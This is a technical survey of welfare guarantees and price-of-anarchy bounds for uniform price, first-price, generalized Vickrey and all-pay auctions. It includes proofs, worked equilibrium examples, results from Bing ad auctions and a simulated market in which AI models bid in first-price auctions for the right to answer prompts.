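Like the second-price auction, the uniform price auction has no efficiency guarantee if bidders can overbid freely. *On the Inefficiency of the Uniform Price Auction* (2012), by Markakis and Telelis, gave the first bounds. They apply to pure equilibria in which bidders have concave valuations and nobody uses a weakly dominated strategy, so every bidder bids her true value for the first unit and never bids more for a later unit than that unit adds to her value. Such equilibria achieve at least 63.2% of optimal welfare, and the bound is tight.

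The weaker assumption that a bidder's bids on any number of units total at most the bidder's value for those units allows worse equilibria. In an example by de Keijzer and colleagues with k units for sale, one bidder values a first unit at k and further units at nothing, and another values every unit at 1. The first bids 1 on all k units and the second bids 0. The first bidder gets everything for free, and the second would have to pay 1 for each unit, so neither gains by changing bids. Welfare is k out of a maximum of 2k − 1, which is 52.6% for ten units and approaches 50% as k grows.

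For a guarantee, they reuse the random bid with a general μ. A uniform price never exceeds a winning bid, so the deviation earns at least as much as in a discriminatory auction:

Σ_i E[u_i] ≥ λ·Opt − μ·E[β_1 + … + β_k], with λ = μ(1 − e^(−1/μ)),

where the β_j are now the winning bids. As in the second-price proof, these total at most the welfare if nobody overbids. Utilities also total at most the welfare, so the equilibrium achieves at least λ/(1 + μ) of the optimum. The best choice, μ ≈ 0.87, gives 31.8% (a ratio of 3.146). The earlier guarantees for Bayes-Nash equilibria were 25% and 15.8%.

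For subadditive valuations, the corresponding guarantees are 25% of the optimal welfare under standard bidding and 15.9% under uniform bidding. If nobody overbids, a pure equilibrium under uniform bidding is also an equilibrium under standard bidding, so pure equilibria achieve at least 25% under both.

The smoothness bounds also hold for several goods sold at the same time, if valuations across goods satisfy an analogue of XOS. They hold for goods sold in sequence if each bidder uses only one kind of good. Selling in sequence halves the guarantee for discriminatory auctions but leaves the 31.8% guarantee unchanged. The proof of the 31.8% bound does not subtract revenue, so it can account for bidders' payments in earlier rounds without lowering the bound.

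The utility step is loose, since bidders' utilities sum to welfare only if the price is 0. In *Tight Welfare Guarantees for Pure Nash Equilibria of the Uniform Price Auction*, Birmpas, Markakis and colleagues (2018) looked directly at the bidders who receive too few units in a pure equilibrium. They proved that welfare is at least 45.7% of the optimum (a ratio of 2.188) for concave valuations, and constructed a two-bidder example under standard bidding that approaches this bound.

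### An equilibrium that approaches 45.7%

We can build such an example by making Alice indifferent between keeping a few free units and buying more. Suppose there are 100 units and Alice values each at 1. She bids 1 on 16 of them and nothing on the rest. Bob has use for only one unit, which is worth about 55.1 to him, but he bids on 84:

1/17, 2/18, 3/19, …, 84/100.

These bids add up to 55.1, so Bob does not overbid. All 100 bids win and the price is 0, so Bob gets his unit for free and cannot do better. To win n units, Alice must displace Bob's n − 16 lowest bids, and the highest bid she displaces becomes the price she pays for each unit.

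| Units Alice wins | Price per unit | Her profit |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0 | 16 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 16 |
| 50 | 0.68 | 16 |
| 100 | 0.84 | 16 |

Welfare is 16 + 55.1 = 71.1. If Bob had one unit and Alice 99, it would be 154.1, so the equilibrium achieves 46.1%. With very many units, if Alice holds a share α of them, the fraction is

(1 + α·ln α) / (2 − α + α·ln α).

Its minimum is 45.7%, at α ≈ 0.159. First-price auctions with budgets have the same worst case, although nobody has a budget here.

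In a discriminatory auction, Bob would lower his bids because he would have to pay them. With a uniform price, his bids cost him nothing, so he has no reason to lower them even though he needs only one unit.

Bob submits 84 different bids, which uniform bidding does not allow. Birmpas and colleagues proved that with two bidders and uniform bidding, pure equilibria achieve at least 50%. Uniform bidding therefore has the better worst case for two bidders, even though it is more restrictive. They asked whether the same is true for more bidders, and Kroll and colleagues have since shown that it is not, by adapting the construction to uniform bidding.

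One way to adapt it is to replace Bob with seven bidders who each ask for 12 units at a single price. Their prices are 12/28, 24/40, 36/52, ..., 84/100. Each needs one unit and values it at 12 times their own bid. Alice still cannot earn more than 16. Welfare is now 75.0 out of 152.0, or 49.3%, which is already below the two-bidder limit. With more units and more such bidders, the share again approaches 45.7%.

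### A deviation that randomizes the quantity

Kroll and colleagues also proved that 45.7% is guaranteed in all coarse correlated equilibria under uniform bidding when valuations are concave, values are known and bidders do not overbid on average. Budgets do not change the figure. ChatGPT 6 Astra worked out the upper bound from the researchers' directions and an earlier starting point, and the researchers then checked and rewrote the proof.

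In this proof a bidder draws a random quantity and bids her full average value for it, instead of drawing a random price as in the first-price proof. The random quantity fits the worst case above, where Alice is indifferent between all quantities from 16 to 100.

Let x be Alice's target and set α = 0.159. The proof has four steps, in which we ignore rounding.

1. She draws t between α·k and k with density γ/min{t, x}, where the constant γ makes the probabilities add up to 1. She then asks for j units, where j is the smaller of t and x, at a price of v(j)/j each. With 100 units and a target of 50, she asks for all 50 about 48% of the time and otherwise for between 16 and 49.
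2. Asking for j units earns at least v(j) − j·β_j. If she wins all j, the price is exactly β_j. If she wins fewer, β_j is at least as high as her bid, so the right side is at most 0, and she never loses money.
3. The density times j always equals γ. By concavity v(j) is at least j·v(x)/x, so averaging over t gives

E[u] ≥ λ·v(x) − γ·(β_1 + … + β_k), where λ = γ·(1 − α)·k/x.

4. The k highest rival bids total at most the rivals' winning bids plus Alice's own payment. If she left, losing bids would take over her units, and none of them exceeds the price she pays.

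The fourth step recovers what the older proof wasted, because it sets part of Alice's charge against money that she does pay. What remains is to divide each bidder's inequality by her λ and add them up. Without overbidding, a bidder's winning bids are worth at most her welfare, so optimal welfare is at most a weighted sum of the bidders' equilibrium welfare. The weight on a bidder with target x is at most

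1/λ + (k − x)/((1 − α)·k).

For a bidder with a small target, λ is 1 and the weight is at most 1 + 1/(1 − α). For a bidder who should receive all k units, the weight is at most ln(1/α)/(1 − α). Targets in between give no larger weight. The two bounds are equal when ln(1/α) = 2 − α, which gives α = 0.159 and a weight of at most 2.188.

### Which cases remain unsettled

The bound for a combination is tight when the guarantee and the example in the table agree. The figures for the uniform price auction assume no overbidding, and the Bayes-Nash figures assume independent values.

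| Auction | Valuations | Equilibria | Bidding | Guarantee | An example achieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory | Any | Pure | Either | 100% | 100% |
| Discriminatory | Concave | Coarse correlated | Either | 63.2% | 63.2% |
| Discriminatory | Concave | Mixed, known values | Standard | 63.2% | 90.2% |
| Discriminatory | Concave | Bayes-Nash | Either | 63.2% | 86.5% |
| Discriminatory | Subadditive | Mixed and Bayes-Nash | Standard | 50% | 50% |
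| Discriminatory | Subadditive | Bayes-Nash | Uniform | 31.6% | 86.5% |
| Uniform price | Concave | Pure, undominated | Standard | 63.2% | 63.2% |
| Uniform price | Concave | Pure | Either | 45.7% | 45.7% |
| Uniform price | Concave | Coarse correlated | Uniform | 45.7% | 45.7% |
| Uniform price | Concave | Coarse correlated | Standard | 31.8% | 45.7% |
| Uniform price | Concave | Bayes-Nash | Either | 31.8% | 45.7% |
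| Uniform price | Subadditive | Pure | Either | 25% | 45.7% |
| Uniform price | Subadditive | Bayes-Nash | Standard | 25% | 45.7% |
| Uniform price | Subadditive | Bayes-Nash | Uniform | 15.9% | 45.7% |

The gap for coarse correlated equilibria under standard bidding may be the easiest to close. Kroll and colleagues limit a bidder's willingness to pay, which equals the total of her winning bids under uniform bidding but can be much less under standard bidding. For example, a bidder who wins two units with bids of 9 and 1 would never pay more than 1 for each, so her willingness to pay is 2, although her winning bids total 10. If we assume instead that the winning bids average no more than the bidder's value, the four steps appear to go through unchanged and would give 45.7% here too, although their theorem does not cover this case.

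Private values are harder to handle. The weights balance each bidder's target against the number of units left for everyone else, but when values are random, a bidder may be due all the units in one draw and none in the next. She can then have the large 1/λ of a big buyer while her rivals' average targets are also large, and the sum of the two terms can exceed 2.188.

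## Comparing the worst case with particular markets

The markets that come close to a worst-case bound are peculiar, like the one in which twins always have the same value. An analyst who can rule out such features can take the worst case over a smaller set of markets. For the first-price auction, knowing that values are independent raises the guarantee from 63% to 86.5%. Values in real markets are seldom exactly independent, but partial knowledge can also help.

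### Measuring the guarantee from observed bids

An auctioneer usually has a record of past bids but not of bidders' values. In *Efficiency Guarantees from Data*, Hoy, Nekipelov and Syrgkanis (2015) take the worst case only over the values and equilibria that could have produced the recorded bids.

For a first-price auction, the record improves one step of the smoothness proof. The proof subtracts the highest rival bid and adds the revenue, and it allows for the two being equal, although the highest rival bid is often lower. Let T_i be the average highest bid that bidder i faces, let T be the largest of these averages, and let

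k = (average revenue) / T,

which is at least 1 in a first-price auction. By the earlier calculation, the random bid with μ = k earns bidder i at least k(1 − e^(−1/k))·v_i − k·T_i on average. Only one bidder receives the item in the best allocation, so the charges k·T_i average at most k·T, which is the revenue. Every equilibrium that fits the bids therefore achieves at least

k(1 − e^(−1/k))

of optimal welfare. This is the formula for competitive efficiency κ, with a measured number in place of a worst case over all bids.

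In first-price auctions, the improvement is small. With values on [0,1] and [0,2], the weaker bidder faces an average bid of 0.396, the stronger one faces 0.283, and revenue averages 0.459. So k is 0.459/0.396, or about 1.16, and the guarantee is 67%, while the auction achieves 98%. More competition lowers the guarantee, because removing one of many bidders hardly changes the highest bid. With n bidders whose values are uniform on [0,1], k is n²/(n² − 1), which gives 70% for two bidders and 63.5% for ten, although both auctions are fully efficient.

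The method is more useful for payment rules that have no worst-case guarantee. For these, T_i is the average, over all winning probabilities from 0 to 1, of the price per unit that bidder i would have had to pay. In the second-price auction where Bob bids 1 and Alice bids 0, the seller receives nothing, so k and the guarantee are both 0. If recorded revenue is high compared with the prices that bidders faced, the guarantee is positive, and it doesn't require assuming that nobody overbids.

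Hoy, Nekipelov and Syrgkanis applied this to one week of advertising auctions on the search engine Bing, for eleven search phrases. Bing ranked advertisers by their bid times a score that could differ from their chance of a click, and a rule like this can lose almost all welfare in the worst case. If the scores had matched the chances of a click, the worst-case guarantee would have been about 34%. For each advertiser, they replayed the week's auctions with every alternative bid in one-cent steps. The resulting guarantee was between 78% and 83% for nine phrases, 51% for another and 32% for the last. The paper reports an average of about 80%, which fits the nine phrases, but the average over all eleven is 73%. The auctions with the two low figures may still have been efficient, but the recorded bids are not enough to rule out inefficiency.

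The bound can be computed without estimating bidders' values, but it assumes that the recorded bids are independent draws from a single equilibrium and that values are independent. It also assumes that bidders maximize value minus payment, which advertisers with budgets or return targets do not do.

The alternative is to infer each bidder's value from her bid, using the map from bids to values that Jin and Lu also use, and then calculate welfare directly. This can give an exact figure instead of a lower bound, but it needs more data. With 1,000 times as many auctions, the error in the inferred values shrinks by a factor of about 10, while the error in the welfare bound shrinks by a factor of about 32. *Advancing Ad Auction Realism* (2023) infers values from real bids for two shopping queries, one with little traffic and one with a lot. It first guesses that values equal bids, then corrects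 the guess repeatedly until the values settle, which takes a few rounds. The inferred values depend on the payment rule, so an analyst has to know the rule first.

### A floor under the competition

*Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets*, by Trivedi and colleagues at Google, proves that close competition protects welfare in markets where AI agents bid in a first-price auction for the right to answer a user's prompt. The winner pays its bid and collects a reward that depends on the quality of its answer. An agent's value for the prompt is its expected reward minus its cost of answering.

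Let M be the expected highest value, and suppose that at least two bidders always value the prompt at αM or more. Then every Bayes-Nash equilibrium without overbidding achieves at least

(1 − 1/e) + α/e

of optimal welfare, even if values are correlated. For α = 0.5 this is 0.632 + 0.184, or about 82%.

The proof has two steps. Write c for αM.

1. The winning bid is never below c. If the item sometimes sold for less, at least two bidders would be willing to pay c, and at most one of them could win. If each in turn raised her low bids to just above the lowest price, their combined gain would be positive, so at least one of them would want to do it.
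2. A bidder with a value v above c can bid c plus a random amount, drawn as if the item were worth v − c. The usual proof then secures 63.2% of the welfare above c. The price already secures the part below c, so welfare is at least c + (1 − 1/e)(M − c).

We can check that this bound is exact by changing the twins example. If we halve every value and add 0.5, Alice's value is still 1, and the twins' common value lies between 0.5 and 0.816. Alice bids 0.5 and wins only when the twins' value is 0.5. Welfare is 0.5 + 0.5 · 0.632 = 0.816, which equals the guarantee for α = 0.5.

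A floor that never fails is a lot to ask, since some prompts may suit only one model. Suppose instead that at least m bidders reach the floor with probability 1 − ε or more. The guarantee becomes

(1 − 1/e) + α · max{0, 1/e − S}, where S = (ε^(m−1) · (m − (m − 1)ε))^(1/m).

The table shows the result for a floor at 90% of the expected highest value.

| How often the floor fails | 2 bidders reach it | 4 bidders reach it | 16 bidders reach it |
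|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 96.3% | 96.3% | 96.3% |
| 1% of prompts | 83.6% | 92.3% | 94.9% |
| 5% of prompts | 68.2% | 83.0% | 89.9% |
| 10% of prompts | 63.2% | 74.1% | 84.0% |

With only two strong bidders, the benefit disappears once the floor fails more than about 7% of the time. Bidders who know that a serious rival is sometimes missing, but not on which prompts, can bid less. If everyone sees the prompt before bidding, the analyst can set a separate floor for each prompt, and the resulting bound is never weaker.

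A platform can also create a floor by entering its own model, announcing that model's value for each prompt and bidding exactly that amount. The guarantee is then (1 − 1/e) + ρ/e, where ρ is the average value of the platform's model as a share of M. The model's value can fall below this share on some prompts.

### Values that are almost independent

Trivedi and colleagues also prove that Jin and Lu's guarantee of 86.5% weakens gradually as values become dependent. They measure dependence by the total variation distance τ, the most that dependence changes the probability of any event. If no value exceeds v̄, every equilibrium without overbidding satisfies

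E[SW] ≥ (1 − 1/e²)·E[Opt] − v̄·η(τ),

where η depends on the number of bidders and goes to 0 as τ does. The theorem also applies separately to each prompt. AI models may all do well on easy prompts and badly on hard ones, which makes their values correlated overall, but the values could be nearly independent once everybody knows the prompt.

The proof evaluates the equilibrium strategies as if values were independent. Each bidder's regret, the most they could gain by deviating, is then at most 2v̄τ. The proof also shows that when values are independent and regrets are small, welfare cannot fall far below 86.5% of the optimum. If it could, a sequence of such cases with ever smaller regrets would lead in the limit to an exact equilibrium that contradicts Jin and Lu's theorem. This step also fills a gap, since Jin and Lu had shown only that some approximate equilibrium achieves 86.5%.

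An argument by limits does not establish how small τ has to be. For smooth value distributions, Trivedi and colleagues replace η(τ) with Cτ and give a formula for C, which they did not try to make small. In their own example with two bidders, C is about 10^24, so the bound improves on 63% only when τ is below roughly 10^−25. The result therefore shows that the guarantee does not drop abruptly from 86.5% under slight dependence, but analysts can't yet use it to calculate a useful guarantee for a market with mild dependence.

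### A simulated market for prompts

To see how far real welfare might be from these bounds, Trivedi and colleagues simulated a market with 110 AI models from EmbedLLM, a data set of model scores on more than 30,000 prompts in mathematics, coding, question answering and reasoning. A model's value for a prompt was its estimated chance of answering correctly, based on the 16 most similar prompts, minus a cost proportional to the model's size. They grouped the prompts into 20 clusters, and each bidder knew the prompt's cluster and its own value.

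They looked for equilibria by fictitious play. Every model started by bidding its value. In each round, the models took turns finding their best response to the others' current bids and moving part of the way towards it. The procedure ended when the bids settled, or after 100 rounds. To look for bad equilibria, they ran an adversarial version in which each model chose the response that reduced welfare most among those that earned at least 95% of its best possible profit.

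| How prompts reach models | Share of optimal welfare | Share in the worst cluster |
|---|---|---|
| First-price auction, typical equilibrium | 99.2% | 96.0% |
| First-price auction, adversarial equilibrium | 98.8% | 93.0% |
| Best model for each cluster | 89.4% | 64.0% |
| Best single model for everything | 78.1% | 6.0% |

The floor theorem guarantees 79.9% of the optimal welfare for this market. In simulations of smaller markets with randomly chosen models, welfare was usually above 95%, and it was higher in markets with a higher guarantee. At the adversarial equilibria, 99.9% of the markets with the lowest guarantees achieved at least 82%, and 99.9% of those with the highest guarantees achieved at least 96%.

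Trivedi and colleagues also picked four groups of four models. The best model for each prompt is worth about the same on average in every group, but the competition it faces differs between groups.

| Group | Average gap between best and second-best value | Largest loss the theorem allows | Loss at the adversarial equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four similar models | 7.7% | 24.2% | 0.4% |
| Four models with different strengths | 17.1% | 27.4% | 1.2% |
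| Two strong and two weak models | 15.9% | 27.9% | 0.8% |
| One strong and three weak models | 35.6% | 29.9% | 5.1% |

A second strong model removes most of the loss, even though half the group is still weak.

The 79.9% figure comes from a theorem about every exact equilibrium without overbidding, given the simulated values. The 98.8% figure describes one outcome of a search, and worse equilibria may exist. The search starts from honest bids and mostly lowers them, so it can miss equilibria that bidders would reach in other ways. In the adversarial version, each model picks the response that does the most harm individually, but these responses may not form the most harmful combination. Each model also chooses only five shading factors per cluster, one for each range of its values, so it might gain from a more detailed strategy that the search never tries.

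The simulation shows that ordinary adjustment can lead to bids that are nearly stable and nearly efficient, and that the loss grows when a strong bidder has no close rival. How well these results apply to a real market depends on the bidders' values, which come from benchmark scores and an assumed cost. Agents still learning to bid could also do better or worse than any equilibrium.

The same data offer limited support for near-independence. On average, the prompt explained 67% of the variation in a model's value, and adding a rival's value explained only 5 percentage points more. However, the values were averages over similar prompts, which favours this result, and a small gain in explained variation does not bound τ. The simulated bidders also knew only the cluster, not the exact prompt.

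### Values that depend on what others know

All these guarantees assume that each bidder knows what the item is worth to her. A buyer who plans to resell a painting doesn't know this, because its worth to her depends on what other people think of it. The smoothness proof does not apply, because she cannot bid half of a value she doesn't know.

In *Price of Anarchy of Simple Auctions with Interdependent Values* (Eden, Feldman and colleagues, 2020), each bidder has a private signal, and her value depends on everyone's signals. Bidders report signals instead of bidding money. The auctioneer knows how signals translate into values and gives the item to the bidder with the highest computed value.

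Without further conditions, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of bidders. Suppose there are 100 bidders and every signal is 1. Alice's value is the sum of all the signals plus 0.01, Bob's is twice his own signal plus 0.02, and each of the other 98 values the item at her own signal. These 98 bidders can never win, because Alice's value is always higher than theirs, so they lose nothing by reporting 0. If they all do, Alice's computed value is 2.01 and Bob's is 2.02, so Bob wins. Welfare is about 2, but would be about 100 if Alice won.

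The example works because the 98 signals greatly affect Alice's value and don't affect Bob's. Let γ be the largest ratio between the effects that one bidder's signal has on the values of any two others. Eden and colleagues assume that each signal affects its owner's value at least as much as anyone else's, and that no bidder reports a signal above her true one. Under these assumptions, they prove that the generalized Vickrey auction, in which the winner pays her value at the lowest report that would have won, guarantees exactly 1/γ of optimal welfare. If each bidder's value is her own signal plus a fixed share of everyone else's, as in a simple model of resale, γ is 1 and every equilibrium is efficient. If γ is 2, the guarantee is 50%. For a second-price version, they prove a guarantee of 1/(1 + γ), or 33% when γ is 2.

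The proof resembles the one for second-price auctions with private values. The bidder with the highest value, v, can earn at least v minus γ times the current winner's value by reporting her true signal, and adding this up gives the bound of 1/(1 + γ). But with n bidders and n² items of uncertain common value, even the best equilibrium without overbidding loses a factor that grows roughly like the logarithm of n.

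### Risk-averse bidders

The standard model also treats a bidder with value 1 as indifferent between paying 0.9 for the item and having a 10% chance of getting it free. Many people would prefer the certain purchase. Kesselheim and Kodric model this preference in *Price of Anarchy for Mechanisms with Risk-Averse Agents* (2018) by applying a concave function to value minus price. They scale the function so that a bidder's utility equals her value when the price is 0, and equals 0 when the price equals her value. At prices in between, her utility is at least her value minus the price.

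A deviation that never loses money therefore gives a risk-averse bidder at least as much utility as it would give a risk-neutral one, so the smoothness inequality still holds. Welfare is now the sum of these utilities and revenue, which can be up to twice the value of the allocation. Converting the guarantee from this measure to the value of the allocation at most halves it, from 63.2% to 31.6% for first-price auctions. The actual effect of risk aversion may be smaller.

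All-pay auctions lose their guarantee altogether when bidders are averse to losses, because any positive bid can lose money. In Kesselheim and Kodric's example, two bidders usually have values below 1 but occasionally have values of up to some large number M. A third bidder always has the value ln(M/2)/3 and dislikes losing money so much that she never bids. Welfare is at most 4, while the optimum grows without limit as M does. The growth is slow. For the optimum to reach 40, M must be about 10^52, and the third bidder's aversion to losses must increase with M as well. Kesselheim and Kodric also show that the loss of welfare is bounded if the steepness of the utility functions is bounded.

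The ranking of auctions changes if bidders instead care about their expected profit minus a multiple of its standard deviation. First-price and all-pay auctions then guarantee at least 1/16 of optimal welfare, measured by the utility bidders perceive, while a second-price auction can have a correlated equilibrium with zero welfare.
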